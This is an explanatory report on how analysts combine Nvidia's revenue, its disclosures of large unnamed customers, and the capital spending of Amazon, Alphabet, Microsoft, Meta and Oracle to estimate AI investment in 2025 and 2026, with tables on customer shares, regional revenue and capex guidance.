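# Nvidia's customer concentration and cloud companies' capital spending as measures of AI investment

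## The two series and why they are read together

Analysts use Nvidia's revenue and the capital spending of the largest cloud companies to estimate how much money is going into artificial intelligence. Nvidia designs the best-selling processors for training and running AI models. Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta and Oracle buy those processors in bulk, install them in data centers, and either rent out the computing power or use it themselves. People in the industry call these five the hyperscalers because they run computing at the largest scale. All six companies are listed in the US and so must publish accounts every quarter. Part of what the five spend ends up as Nvidia's revenue, so some purchases are counted in both figures.

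For the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion, 20% more than in the quarter before and 103% more than a year earlier. Of that, $107.6 billion came from Data Center, the part of the business that sells processors, networking gear and complete systems for data centers. On the buyers' side, Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, put the combined capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta at over $210 billion for July to September 2026, up 84% on a year earlier. (Fitzgerald does not count Oracle.)

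Nvidia does not receive half of all cloud spending, even though $107.6 billion is about half of $210 billion. The $210 billion also paid for land, buildings, power equipment and other companies' chips, a large part of the $107.6 billion came from customers other than those four, and the two figures cover different weeks.

### Revenue, capex and guidance

Revenue is what a company charges for the goods and services it has delivered. Under US accounting rules, a seller records revenue when the buyer takes control of the goods, whether or not the buyer has paid.

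Capital spending, or capex, is money that a company spends on long-lived assets such as buildings, servers and chips. The company deducts the cost from profit over the years it expects to use the asset, through a yearly charge called depreciation. In remarks that Fitzgerald quotes, Alphabet told investors in October that its servers and networking equipment generally have useful lives of six years and its data centers seven to 40. With equal charges over six years, $6 million of servers would reduce profit by $1 million a year, but the full $6 million would count as capex at the start. Anyone who wants to know how much a company is investing now therefore looks at capex rather than the costs in its profit statement.

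Guidance is a company's public forecast of its own figures. Nvidia gives it for the next quarter's revenue, while the cloud companies mostly give it for a year's capex. Results can exceed guidance, and companies can raise their guidance during the year. In May 2026 Nvidia (2026) forecast revenue of $91.0 billion for the July quarter, plus or minus 2%, and then reported $96.2 billion, above the top of that range. The combined 2026 capex guidance of the four companies in Fitzgerald's count rose from over $640 billion in January to between $720 billion and $740 billion in October.

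### The path of an order

A cloud company that wants more racks of Nvidia's processors will often order them from a contract server maker (an "ODM", for original design manufacturer), typically a Taiwanese firm that builds servers to the customer's specification. The server maker buys the processors from Nvidia, assembles and tests the racks, and ships them. The sums and dates in the example below are invented, but the entries are in their usual order.

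| Date | Event | Nvidia | Server maker | Cloud company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2026 | Cloud company orders racks for $100 million | No entry | An order, no revenue | A commitment, no capex |
| October 10 | Nvidia delivers $70 million of processors and networking gear to the server maker | Revenue of $70 million | Inventory of $70 million | No entry |
| November 20 | Server maker delivers the finished racks | No entry | Revenue of $100 million | New equipment worth $100 million, and a debt for the same sum |
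| December 20 | The racks start work | No entry | No entry | Depreciation begins |
| January 15, 2027 | Cloud company pays | No entry | Cash of $100 million | Cash capex of $100 million |

In this example, Nvidia records the revenue first, in the quarter that ended on October 25. The cloud company adds the racks to its assets in the last quarter of 2026 and reports the payment in its cash-flow statement in the first quarter of 2027. An analyst uses one of these two later dates, depending on the definition of capex. Some companies publish cash paid, and some totals add finance leases, which are long leases that the accounts treat much like purchases.

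If a server maker pays Nvidia $70 million for processors and sells the finished servers for $100 million, its revenue already includes the $70 million that went to Nvidia. Adding server makers' sales to Nvidia's sales would therefore count the same processors twice.

Cloud companies and Nvidia sign commitments long before the money appears in capex or revenue. Alphabet said on the call that Fitzgerald quotes that it had $924 billion in future purchase commitments at the end of September. Nvidia (2026) reported $279 billion in supply and capacity commitments to its own suppliers in its filing for the quarter ending July 26, 2026, up from $119 billion a quarter earlier. These had reached $390 billion by the next set of results, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a machine-written summary of the company's November filing. These sums give an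 idea of what both sides expect, but they will turn into sales and capex only over several years.

The gap between delivery and payment has grown this year. Customers owed Nvidia $38.5 billion in late January and $63.1 billion in late July. This debt grew faster than sales, rising from 56% of the quarter's revenue to 66%. Nvidia attributes the increase to longer payment terms for certain creditworthy customers on large, multi-quarter agreements. Where those customers are cloud companies that report cash capex, their spending will trail Nvidia's revenue by longer than it used to.

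The time from delivery to working server has shrunk. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that hyperscalers brought Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest platform, into production in about a month, half the time its predecessor, Grace Blackwell, took. This timing assumes a finished building with power. Nvidia says that expanding land, power and "shell" (the building without its equipment) is a complex process that takes several years, and warns investors that customers may postpone purchases if they have nowhere to put the hardware.

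Some orders take a different route. A cloud company can buy directly from Nvidia and finish the racks in-house or hire an integrator, so Nvidia's revenue and the buyer's new equipment appear at nearly the same time. A hyperscaler can also rent capacity from an AI cloud, a younger company such as CoreWeave or Nebius that rents out AI computing. The AI cloud buys the servers and books the capex, while the hyperscaler books rent unless the contract counts as a finance lease. The hyperscaler's demand can therefore raise Nvidia's revenue without adding to its own capex.

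### Two ways of sorting the same sale

Nvidia calls a company that buys from it a direct customer. Direct customers include server makers, distributors, system integrators, and some cloud companies and AI developers. An indirect customer gets Nvidia's products through a direct one. A cloud company may be both, buying some systems from Nvidia and others from a server maker.

Nvidia has its own sales records for direct customers, but it has to estimate revenue from indirect customers using purchase orders, product specifications, internal sales data and other sources. In the example above, the $70 million would count toward both the server maker's share of Nvidia's revenue as a direct customer and the cloud company's share as an indirect one, so adding the two shares together would count the same revenue twice.

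The distinction also affects Nvidia's figures by country, because the company assigns each sale to the country where the direct customer has its headquarters. Revenue from Taiwanese customers rose from $12.0 billion in the April quarter to $27.0 billion in the July quarter, while revenue from American customers fell from $63.8 billion to $60.1 billion. This probably reflects a larger share of orders going through Taiwanese server makers rather than a data center boom in Taiwan and a slight slump in the United States. Nvidia cautions that the end customer and the shipping destination may be somewhere else.

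Since the first quarter of its fiscal 2027, Nvidia has also divided Data Center revenue by the kind of company the products are for. It previously divided this revenue into computing and networking. Nvidia defines Hyperscale as revenue from "the public clouds and the world's largest consumer internet companies". The rest is ACIE (AI Clouds, Industrial and Enterprise), which covers AI clouds, ordinary businesses and government-sponsored data centers. Edge Computing covers sales outside data centers, including those for PCs, game consoles, cars and robots. In the October quarter, Hyperscale revenue was $60.1 billion, ACIE $47.5 billion and Edge Computing $8.2 billion, according to secwatch.observer's summary.

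Hyperscale is the closest category Nvidia publishes to the hyperscalers' capex, but the match is imperfect. Nvidia names no companies in the definition, so the category may not match the five in this account, and capacity that a hyperscaler rents from an AI cloud counts as ACIE. In the July quarter, Nvidia also moved one unnamed company from ACIE to Hyperscale because the company's business model had changed, and restated earlier figures to match. The restatement raised Hyperscale revenue for the April quarter from $37.9 billion to $43.1 billion, which means that one company accounted for about $5.2 billion of sales in three months. It also cut ACIE from half of Data Center revenue to 43%.

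### The reporting calendars

The companies do not divide the year in the same way. These are the quarters that lie closest to the summer of 2026:

| Company | Fiscal year ends | Quarter | The company's name for it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia | Last Sunday in January | July 27 to October 25, 2026 | Third quarter of fiscal 2027 |
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta | December 31 | July 1 to September 30, 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
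| Microsoft | June 30 | July 1 to September 30, 2026 | First quarter of fiscal 2027 |
| Oracle | May 31 | June 1 to August 31, 2026 | First quarter of fiscal 2027 |

Nvidia's quarters end in late January, April, July and October, and its fiscal 2027 is roughly the calendar year 2026. Microsoft's fiscal 2027 runs from July 2026 to June 2027. These labels cause much confusion. *Hyperscalers Hit $700 Billion in 2026 AI Spending Plans* (Ehsan, 2026) lists Alphabet's capex for "Q1" beside Microsoft's for "fiscal Q3", though both figures cover January to March. The sum in TechPowerUp's headline *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* was revenue, and earnings were $65.3 billion. The headline also departs from Nvidia's own numbering, in which the third quarter of 2026 ended in October 2025, with revenue of $57.0 billion.

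Even when the quarters are labeled correctly, they overlap only partly. Of the 91 days in Nvidia's October quarter, 66 fall in July to September and 25 in October. Oracle's quarter ended eight weeks before Nvidia's. These differences matter because Nvidia's sales are growing quickly. Its revenue grew by 20% in one quarter, and at that pace, shifting the quarter by 25 days changes its revenue by about 5%.

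Quarters can also differ in length. Nvidia's fiscal 2027 has 53 weeks, and the extra week falls in the quarter that ends in January. The company expects revenue of $130.0 billion for that quarter, plus or minus 3%, according to the outlook that TechPowerUp reprints. That would be 12% more than in the October quarter, but revenue per week would rise only 4%, from $8.9 billion to $9.3 billion.

### Why forecasters want a total

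AI developers have made their models more capable in large part by using more computing power, so people who forecast AI progress want to know how fast the supply can grow. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources going into AI, argues that the leading developers still use only a minority of the world's AI computing power and can expand for a while by taking a larger share. That room may run out within a few years, and their growth would then depend on how fast the total supply grows. AI capital spending is already close to $1 trillion a year, so speeding up the growth of that supply would take dramatic economic changes. On this argument, total spending limits how long the developers can keep expanding at their recent pace.

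Dollar figures are a rough proxy for computing power, but often the best one available. Blackwood (2026) points out in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* that Nvidia gave neither a shipment count nor an average price for its new Vera Rubin systems.

Neither series alone measures total AI investment. Hyperscaler capex leaves out private companies and companies outside the United States, and some of it is unrelated to AI, as Goldman Sachs objects. Nvidia's revenue includes sales to such companies but leaves out spending on buildings, power equipment and rival chips. Each series can at least be used to correct the other. Epoch AI (2026) combines them to estimate how many Nvidia chips each hyperscaler owns. It starts from Nvidia's disclosures about the combined share of revenue from its largest customers, divides that revenue among the companies using analysts' estimates,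 and then checks and adjusts the result against their capex.

Official statistics are hard to use instead because the national accounts, from which governments calculate gross domestic product (GDP), have no category for AI investment. They record an AI server as computer equipment and a data center as construction. A second difficulty, according to Federal Reserve economists quoted by the Turkish news site Harici, is that much of the equipment is imported. An imported server raises investment and imports by the same amount, and because GDP excludes imports, the purchase by itself leaves GDP unchanged. GDP growth can therefore understate a spending boom.

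Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2026) attribute the general problem to the difficulty of deciding what counts as AI production and of finding source data for it. They are summarizing a paper by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles American GDP. Outside groups meanwhile piece together their own estimates. Epoch AI, for example, estimates US data center investment by combining the Census Bureau's figure for data center construction, the amount by which spending on computers exceeds its earlier trend, and its own estimate for networking equipment. In June 2026, BEA promised to publish experimental statistics on the size of the American AI economy before the end of the year, and described them as early estimates (BEA 2026).

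## What Nvidia's filings reveal about its largest buyers

### The 10% rule

Nvidia does not name its largest buyers, but it must disclose how much of its revenue they bring in. The US accounting standard on segment reporting, ASC 280, requires a listed company that earns 10% or more of its revenue from a single customer to disclose that fact, the amount, and the part of the business that made the sales. The company does not have to name the customer. A parent company and its subsidiaries count as one customer.

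The rule covers only direct customers, the companies that buy from Nvidia itself. A cloud company that gets all its processors through server makers could account for a fifth of Nvidia's revenue and never appear among the disclosed percentages. A server maker with ten clients could appear as one very large customer.

The percentages below come from Nvidia's quarterly reports for October 2025, April 2026 and July 2026. The last column is the combined share multiplied by revenue.

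| Period | Revenue | Direct customers at 10% or more | Combined share | Approximate value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quarter to April 2025 (Q1 fiscal 2026) | $44.1 billion | 16%, 14% | 30% | $13 billion |
| Quarter to July 2025 (Q2) | $46.7 billion | 23%, 16% | 39% | $18 billion |
| First half of fiscal 2026 | $90.8 billion | 20%, 15% | 35% | $32 billion |
| Quarter to October 2025 (Q3) | $57.0 billion | 22%, 15%, 13%, 11% | 61% | $35 billion |
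| Quarter to April 2026 (Q1 fiscal 2027) | $81.6 billion | 21%, 17%, 16% | 54% | $44 billion |
| Quarter to July 2026 (Q2) | $96.2 billion | 16% | 16% | $15 billion |
| First half of fiscal 2027 | $177.8 billion | 16%, 15%, 13% | 44% | $78 billion |

The quarter to January 2026 has no row because the annual report covers the whole fiscal year. In its *Segment Information* note, Nvidia reported that its largest direct customer accounted for 22% of fiscal 2026 revenue. If the same company was the largest all year, subtracting its purchases in the first three quarters gives it about 25% of the January quarter's revenue, or between 22% and 27% allowing for rounding.

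The table ends at July 2026. Customer shares for the October quarter should appear in the full quarterly report. Insider's *NVIDIA reported $115.8 billion in revenue for the third quarter of 2027* (2026), a summary of filings prepared with AI, described that report as upcoming on November 18.

The combined share is a poor measure of concentration because it jumps whenever a customer crosses the 10% threshold. A buyer that grows from 9.9% of revenue to 11% adds 11 points to the disclosed total, though its own share has risen by only about one point. Between July and October 2025, the total rose from 39% to 61%. If July's two customers were among October's four, those four could already have accounted for as much as 59% of revenue in July, with two of them just under 10% each.

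### Working out what happened in July 2026

The fall from 54% to 16% in 2026 is even more misleading. Nvidia applies the 10% threshold separately to each reporting period, so a customer can meet it for the half-year but not for one of the quarters. Three customers met it for the half-year, but only one did for the July quarter. At least two of the three must therefore have fallen below 10% in the July quarter, and the half-year figures show how much they must have bought in the April quarter to compensate.

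The customer that accounted for 13% of Nvidia's half-year revenue bought about $23.1 billion over the six months. If it was below the threshold in the July quarter, it bought less than $9.6 billion that quarter and at least $13.5 billion in the April quarter, or 16.5% of April-quarter revenue. Because Nvidia rounds its percentages, the true minimum is 15.4%. On the same assumption, and after allowing for rounding, the 15% customer accounted for at least 19.8% of April-quarter revenue and the 16% customer for at least 22.0%.

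Nvidia's April report confirms the calculation and narrows the possibilities. The three customers that quarter had 21%, 17% and 16%. The largest half-year customer would have needed 22% in April to drop below the threshold in July. No customer had that much, so it must be the one with 16% in July. The 15% customer needed almost 20% in April, so it was the one with 21%. The third customer had either 17% or 16% in April, and 17% fits slightly better.

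| Share of half-year | April quarter | July quarter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16% | 16% or 17%, $13 billion to $14 billion | 16%, about $15.4 billion |
| 15% | 21%, about $17.1 billion | Just under 10%, about $9.5 billion |
| 13% | 17% or 16%, $13 billion to $14 billion | Just under 10%, about $9 billion |

April's largest buyer thus cut its direct purchases by almost half in three months. The three companies' combined share of revenue fell from 54% to about 35%, half the drop in the disclosed totals. All other buyers' purchases rose from about $37 billion to $62 billion, and none of these buyers individually reached $9.6 billion.

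The ranking was steadier a year earlier. The same customer must have been the largest in both the April and July quarters of 2025, with 16% and then 23%, because no other pairing of the figures gives a half-year share of 20%.

### Where the buyers have their headquarters

Nvidia's revenue by headquarters moved sharply in the same three months. These figures, too, follow direct customers. (Nvidia switched to this method from billing addresses in 2025, according to AiSeek's *NVIDIA posts record $115.8 billion in revenue* (2026), a news summary, so regional figures from older filings are not comparable.)

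| Customer's headquarters | July 2025 quarter | April 2026 quarter | July 2026 quarter | Change, April to July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | $32.9 billion | $63.8 billion | $60.1 billion | −$3.7 billion |
| Taiwan | $8.9 billion | $12.0 billion | $27.0 billion | +$15.0 billion |
| China, including Hong Kong | $4.0 billion | $4.6 billion | $7.9 billion | +$3.3 billion |
| Other | $1.0 billion | $1.3 billion | $1.3 billion | None |
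| Total | $46.7 billion | $81.6 billion | $96.2 billion | +$14.6 billion |

Together, this table and the customer shares show where the largest buyers are based, assuming that Nvidia assigns each corporate group to one headquarters. The smallest of April's three large buyers spent at least $12.6 billion, while all Taiwanese customers together spent $12.0 billion, so all three must be American. The largest buyer in July 2025 must also be American, since it spent about $10.8 billion when the Taiwanese total was $8.9 billion. None of these buyers can be Foxconn, Quanta or another Taiwanese server maker.

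The one customer disclosed for the July 2026 quarter was also among the three disclosed for the April quarter, so it is American too. No Taiwanese company reached 10% of Nvidia's revenue in the July quarter, which means at least three of them shared the $27.0 billion. When business moves from one American buyer to several Taiwanese ones, the disclosed concentration falls even if the processors end up in the same data centers.

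That is probably a large part of what happened. The two American buyers that dropped below the threshold bought about $12 billion less from Nvidia directly, while Taiwanese companies bought $15 billion more. Hyperscale revenue grew 13%. Suppose both buyers were hyperscalers that had no other route to Nvidia's products and really did cut back. They would have made up $31 billion of the $43 billion in Hyperscale revenue in the April quarter, and the remaining hyperscalers would have had to raise their purchases from $12 billion to about $30 billion in one quarter. It is much more plausible that the two kept buying and had Taiwanese firms build more of their racks. If the two were American server makers instead, their clients most likely gave more of the work to Taiwanese rivals, which is also a change of route.

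A change of route explains the sudden drop in concentration, and the near doubling of the Taiwanese share of revenue from 15% to 28%, better than a change in who wanted the chips. The regional totals alone don't prove this, because new demand could have arrived entirely through Taiwan while American customers bought $3.7 billion less. Large deliveries also bunch together, so a buyer that received a big batch in April may have needed less in July. A change of route also can't explain the $14.6 billion growth in Nvidia's total revenue, which was additional business.

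The headquarters figures reveal little about final buyers, as two other disclosures show. In the annual report, Nvidia attributed 76% of its Data Center revenue from Taiwanese customers to end customers in the United States and Europe. Chinese customers accounted for $7.9 billion of revenue in the July quarter of 2026, but shipments of Nvidia's older Hopper data center processors to China made up less than 1% of Data Center revenue, or under $0.9 billion. Most of the $7.9 billion must have come from other products or from goods shipped elsewhere.

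### Attempts to put names to the buyers

Nvidia has labeled its large customers with letters in some filings, and readers have tried to match "Customer A" to Microsoft or Meta because both spend so much. An American headquarters fits either company, but it also fits Dell and Super Micro, which build servers around Nvidia's processors and sell them to many clients. A letter also doesn't reliably refer to the same company from one filing to the next. The order can change quickly, as in the calculation above, where April's largest customer was not July's. In its 2026 reports, Nvidia dropped the letters and gave only the percentages.

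Nvidia only recently began listing cloud companies as direct customers. In its annual report for fiscal 2025, it listed makers of graphics cards, distributors, server makers and system integrators as direct customers and cloud companies as indirect ones, though it added that some customers buy directly and complete the systems themselves or with an integrator's help. By the fiscal 2026 report, Nvidia had added cloud companies and AI model makers to the direct list while also keeping them on the indirect one.

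Under the new wording, one of the large percentages could belong to a cloud company or an AI developer, but the wording doesn't show that any of them does. Readers can also no longer safely assume that a large direct customer is a middleman, as they reasonably might have before.

Nvidia discloses less about its indirect customers. In the April 2026 report, it wrote that it earns a significant amount of revenue from a limited number of them, "some individually representing 10% or more of our revenue." It gave no count or percentages, though "some" implies at least two. Adding their revenue shares to those of the direct customers in the table would count some sales twice.

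In the same report, Nvidia estimates that "one AI research and deployment company" contributed a meaningful amount of its revenue in the April quarter by purchasing cloud services from Nvidia's customers. OpenAI is a good guess, since it has long described itself with that phrase, though Nvidia does not confirm it. The company need not own any Nvidia processors. Its payments for cloud services give the cloud companies a reason to order more processors, and Nvidia attributes the resulting sales to those companies or their server makers.

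Analysts who want named buyers therefore have to bring in outside evidence, as Epoch AI does.

### The four extra customers of August 2025

In August 2025, several press reports listed six very large Nvidia customers for the July quarter: the two with 23% and 16% of revenue, and four more with 14%, 11%, 11% and 10%. Together they would have made up 85% of revenue. Sales outside data centers were another 12%, so unless the six also bought much of that, only about 3% would have been left for all other data center customers.

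Nvidia's report for July 2026 rules this out. It repeats the figures for the July 2025 quarter for comparison and lists only two customers, at 23% and 16%. If the other four had each reached 10%, Nvidia would have had to list them too.

The 2025 articles most likely took the four percentages from the year-earlier figures, which quarterly reports print next to the current ones, and attributed them to the wrong year. In August 2024 the press widely reported that four unnamed customers had made up 46% of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to July 2024, with shares of 14%, 11%, 11% and 10%. A less likely explanation is that the articles confused revenue with accounts receivable, the money that customers still owe, whose concentration Nvidia also discloses. Game Industry Library (2025), summarizing the October 2025 filing, noted that four direct customers accounted for a significant portion of receivables,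 but that was three months later.

### How much the concentration matters

Nvidia sold more than half its output to three buyers in the April quarter, which would seem to make it heavily dependent on them. One customer accounted for 16% of revenue in the July quarter, buying about $15.4 billion of products. At that rate, losing it would cost Nvidia more than $60 billion a year in revenue. Large buyers can also press for better terms, and some cloud companies design their own AI chips.

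The amount customers owe Nvidia rose again, to $81 billion at the end of October 2026, or 70% of a quarter's revenue. Insider attributes the increase to the launch of the Rubin products and the longer payment terms. Nvidia is in effect lending more to its buyers, and if a few of them owe most of the balance, one late payer could cause a noticeable shortfall in cash.

Nvidia's $390 billion in supply commitments, which have grown mainly because of long-term memory contracts, would make it hard for the company to shrink if orders fell. Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8% for the October quarter, which means the products it sold that quarter cost it about $29 billion. At that rate, the commitments equal more than three years of product costs. Growing sales would use them up faster, but if a large customer left, Nvidia would be left with components it had agreed to buy for that customer's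 orders.

The usual reply is that Nvidia cannot make enough processors to meet demand, so if one buyer cancels, another will buy them and Nvidia will lose little but time. In August 2026, Nvidia reported "certain supply constraints" and said that AI clouds and AI model makers had significant demand for computing that they could not fully meet. The July quarter might seem to confirm this, since the largest direct buyer in the April quarter cut its purchases by almost half and Nvidia's revenue still grew 18%.

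That quarter is weaker evidence than it looks, because the buyer or its clients may simply have had Taiwanese companies build the racks. If so, no demand disappeared and Nvidia had no supply to redirect. A proper test would require a large end customer to stop buying, which the direct-customer percentages cannot show.

During a shortage, Nvidia can probably sell the processors from one canceled order to another buyer, but that buyer may be less creditworthy. Nvidia says many AI clouds and model makers lack the credit rating to finance the data centers they want, and it has begun to support some of them with guarantees and contracts. A processor redirected from Microsoft to a young AI cloud brings in the same revenue with a greater risk of nonpayment. If several large buyers cut back together, the shortage would end, and Nvidia could no longer count on others to take the processors. They might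 well cut back together, since they all depend on demand for AI services and at least one AI company rents from several of them. OpenAI has contracts with Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, so trouble at OpenAI could reduce the orders of three buyers that look independent in Nvidia's accounts.

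## How cloud companies' capital spending becomes Nvidia revenue

Cloud companies publish their capital spending under their own names, so their figures are a useful check on Nvidia's unnamed customers. The table uses Fitzgerald's October 2026 count. Microsoft's quarterly figure is the $210 billion total minus the other three companies' figures.

| Company | Capex, July to September 2026 | Change on a year earlier | Guidance in January | Guidance in July | Guidance in October |
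| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | +118% | $200 billion | $220 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | +114% | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | About $45 billion | About +30% | Over $140 billion (estimate) | $175 billion | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | +80% | $115–135 billion | $130–145 billion | $135–145 billion |
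| Total | Over $210 billion | +84% | Over $640 billion | $720–745 billion | $720–740 billion |

### What each company counts

Amazon's $78.7 billion figure covers the whole company, including its warehouses. Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud business, accounted for $51.1 billion. Spending outside AWS rose from about $11 billion in the previous quarter to about $28 billion, so most of Amazon's record increase was outside AWS. The quarterly figure also includes finance leases, while Amazon's $220 billion guidance covers only cash capital spending.

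Alphabet's reported capex is the cash it pays for property and equipment. The company makes its own AI chips, called TPUs, and has begun to sell TPU systems to other companies. It records the parts for those systems as inventory, so its capex doesn't include what it spends on them.

Microsoft includes finance leases in its capital spending and counts the full value of a lease when it begins. The $170 billion is almost certainly for calendar 2026, not Microsoft's fiscal year. If it covered the fiscal year ending in June 2027, Microsoft would have $125 billion left for three quarters. That averages about $42 billion a quarter, less than it spent in the latest quarter.

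Meta counts repayments on finance leases as capex, so a lease adds to its capex gradually. Some of its data centers add little during construction. For example, Meta owns 20% of projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion in total, and it will start renting the sites in 2028 and 2029. Its partners are paying the other $33 billion.

Oracle is the smallest spender of the five. In its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) in August, Nvidia told investors to expect nearly $800 billion of capex from the top five hyperscalers in 2026. Guidance from the other four then totaled $720 billion to $745 billion. If Oracle is the fifth company and the definitions match, its capex would be $55 billion to $80 billion. Oracle rents most of its data center buildings, so equipment probably makes up a larger share of its capex than of the others'.

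These differences make calculations with the totals unreliable. The first four companies had spent over $515 billion by the end of September. If Alphabet and Meta meet their guidance, Amazon and Microsoft would have about $93 billion left to spend in the last quarter of 2026, compared with $124 billion in the quarter before. A sudden cut of that size is unlikely, so either they will exceed their guidance or the finance leases in Amazon's past spending have made the remainder look too small.

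### Why the guidance moved

The four companies' guidance rose by about $85 billion between January and October, using the midpoint of each range. Microsoft accounts for $30 billion of that, but its January figure was Fitzgerald's estimate, so the true increase is uncertain. Amazon and Alphabet each added $20 billion, and Meta added $15 billion.

In October, Microsoft lowered its figure by $5 billion because of delayed "third party capacity deliveries", so the cut reflects late supply rather than weaker demand. The delayed capacity is probably leased, and leased capacity enters Microsoft's capex only when the lease begins. Meta raised the bottom of its range by $5 billion, so the low end of the total stayed at $720 billion.

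How a delay affects Nvidia depends on what is late. If a landlord has not finished a building, Microsoft may put off the servers meant for it. If an AI cloud company is late in handing over a working cluster, Nvidia may already have sold that company the processors, in which case only Microsoft's side of the transaction moves to a later quarter.

### What a dollar of capex buys

Alphabet gives the most useful breakdown of its capital spending. In the September quarter, the vast majority went into technical infrastructure. About 65% of that was for servers and networking equipment, and 35% was for data centers. Alphabet therefore spent at most about $33 billion on servers and networking equipment that quarter.

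Applying the same split to all four companies shows roughly where each dollar of capital spending went that quarter. This counts all of it as technical infrastructure, except Amazon's spending outside AWS.

| Part of the dollar | Cents | How to get it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon outside AWS | 13 | $28 billion of $210 billion |
| Data centers | 30 | 35% of the remaining 87 cents |
| Nvidia products | 29 | Hyperscale revenue of $60.1 billion, divided by $210 billion |
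| All other servers and networking | 28 | What remains |

The Nvidia share is probably too high, and the last row too low, because Hyperscale revenue includes purchases by companies other than these four. The last row covers custom accelerators (AI chips that cloud companies design for themselves), other suppliers' networking equipment, ordinary servers, memory, and server makers' assembly charges. Company accounts don't separate these items, and the mix must vary a lot between companies. Alphabet, with its TPUs, probably spends a smaller share of its money on Nvidia products than Meta does.

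Memory is especially hard to account for because some of it is inside Nvidia's products, and so is included in the 29 cents, while cloud companies and server makers buy more of it separately. In August, Nvidia described "extreme pricing conditions in memory" and said its own price increases would take effect in the quarter that starts in February 2027. Higher prices can raise both capital spending and Nvidia's revenue without adding any computing power.

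An AI boom can also increase cloud companies' purchases of non-AI equipment, like ordinary servers. Amazon says that customers who spend more on AI also use more of its core services, such as storage.

Nvidia expects to receive a larger share of customers' capital spending as they move to newer systems. It estimates its potential revenue per gigawatt of data center capacity at roughly $18 billion for its Hopper generation, $25 billion for Blackwell and $40 billion for Vera Rubin, which includes more kinds of chips and networking. At those figures, a company would pay Nvidia 60% more to fill the same capacity with Vera Rubin instead of Blackwell. These are Nvidia's own estimates, and customers may buy some of the parts elsewhere.

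### Hyperscale and ACIE since fiscal 2025

Nvidia has published its split of Data Center revenue back to the quarter that ended in April 2024. The last column compares this series with an earlier version, from before Nvidia moved one company from ACIE to Hyperscale, to show how much that company was buying.

| Quarter to | Hyperscale | ACIE | Hyperscale share | Purchases by the company that moved |
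| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2024 | $10.9 billion | $11.6 billion | 48% | $0.2 billion |
| July 2024 | $13.4 billion | $12.9 billion | 51% | $2.8 billion |
| October 2024 | $15.6 billion | $15.1 billion | 51% | $2.2 billion |
| January 2025 | $19.9 billion | $15.6 billion | 56% | $0.9 billion |
| April 2025 | $22.3 billion | $16.9 billion | 57% | $4.7 billion |
| July 2025 | $24.2 billion | $16.9 billion | 59% | $0.3 billion |
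| October 2025 | $35.1 billion | $16.1 billion | 69% | $4.8 billion |
| January 2026 | $42.2 billion | $20.1 billion | 68% | $8.4 billion |
| April 2026 | $43.1 billion | $32.2 billion | 57% | $5.2 billion |
| July 2026 | $48.7 billion | $40.3 billion | 55% | Unknown |
| October 2026 | $60.1 billion | $47.5 billion | 56% | Unknown |

*Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals* (Tunguz, 2026) cites Nvidia's commentary and earnings call for the October 2026 figures. These figures agree with Nvidia's older numbers, since the 71% annual growth that Tunguz gives for Hyperscale matches a rise from $35.1 billion to $60.1 billion.

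Hyperscale drove Nvidia's growth through 2025, and then ACIE took over. In the quarter to October 2025, Hyperscale revenue rose 125% from a year earlier, while ACIE revenue rose only 6%. A year later, Hyperscale was growing by 71% and ACIE by 195%. In August, Chen (2026) pointed out in *Nvidia's hyperscale revenue doubled again* that the acceleration in Data Center growth came entirely from ACIE, not from the hyperscale customers people usually assume are behind it.

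The company that moved bought almost nothing from Nvidia in the July 2025 quarter. Two quarters later it bought $8.4 billion of products, or 12% of Nvidia's total revenue for that quarter. Part of the rise and fall in Hyperscale revenue therefore comes from the timing of one customer's deliveries.

In August, Nvidia said customers beyond the hyperscalers "will represent roughly half" of its Data Center business. The headline of Estrada (2026), *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business*, put this in the present tense. Those customers' share was 45% that quarter and fell to 44% in the next.

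### Two ratios

One ratio divides Nvidia's Hyperscale revenue by the four companies' capital spending, and a second divides all of Nvidia's Data Center revenue by the same spending. Fitzgerald's growth rates and running total give approximate capital spending for three earlier quarters.

| Capex quarter | Four companies' capex | Hyperscale revenue as a share | Data Center revenue as a share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
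| July to September 2025 | $114 billion | 31% | 45% |
| January to March 2026 | $133 billion | 32% | 57% |
| April to June 2026 | $172 billion | 28% | 52% |
| July to September 2026 | $210 billion | 29% | 51% |

Over the year to September 2026, the Hyperscale ratio fell by about two percentage points and the Data Center ratio rose by six. They diverged because ACIE revenue, which appears only in the Data Center ratio, nearly tripled. It grew by $31 billion, while Hyperscale revenue grew by $25 billion. Most of that $31 billion came from customers whose spending isn't in the four companies' capex, so the Data Center ratio isn't a share of that capex and could exceed 100% if AI clouds grew large enough.

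The fall in the Hyperscale ratio is too small to show that cloud companies are replacing Nvidia's processors with their own. Nvidia's quarters end almost a month after the cloud companies', and matching their quarters differently can reverse the trend.

| Method | Hyperscale ratio, 2025 | Hyperscale ratio, 2026 | Data Center ratio, 2025 | Data Center ratio, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nearest quarters | 30.8% | 28.6% | 44.9% | 51.2% |
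| Nvidia's sales realigned to July to September | 28.3% | 27.4% | 42.7% | 49.3% |
| Nvidia's sales one quarter earlier | 21.2% | 23.2% | 36.0% | 42.4% |
| Amazon's capex outside AWS removed | 34.0% | 33.0% | 49.6% | 59.0% |

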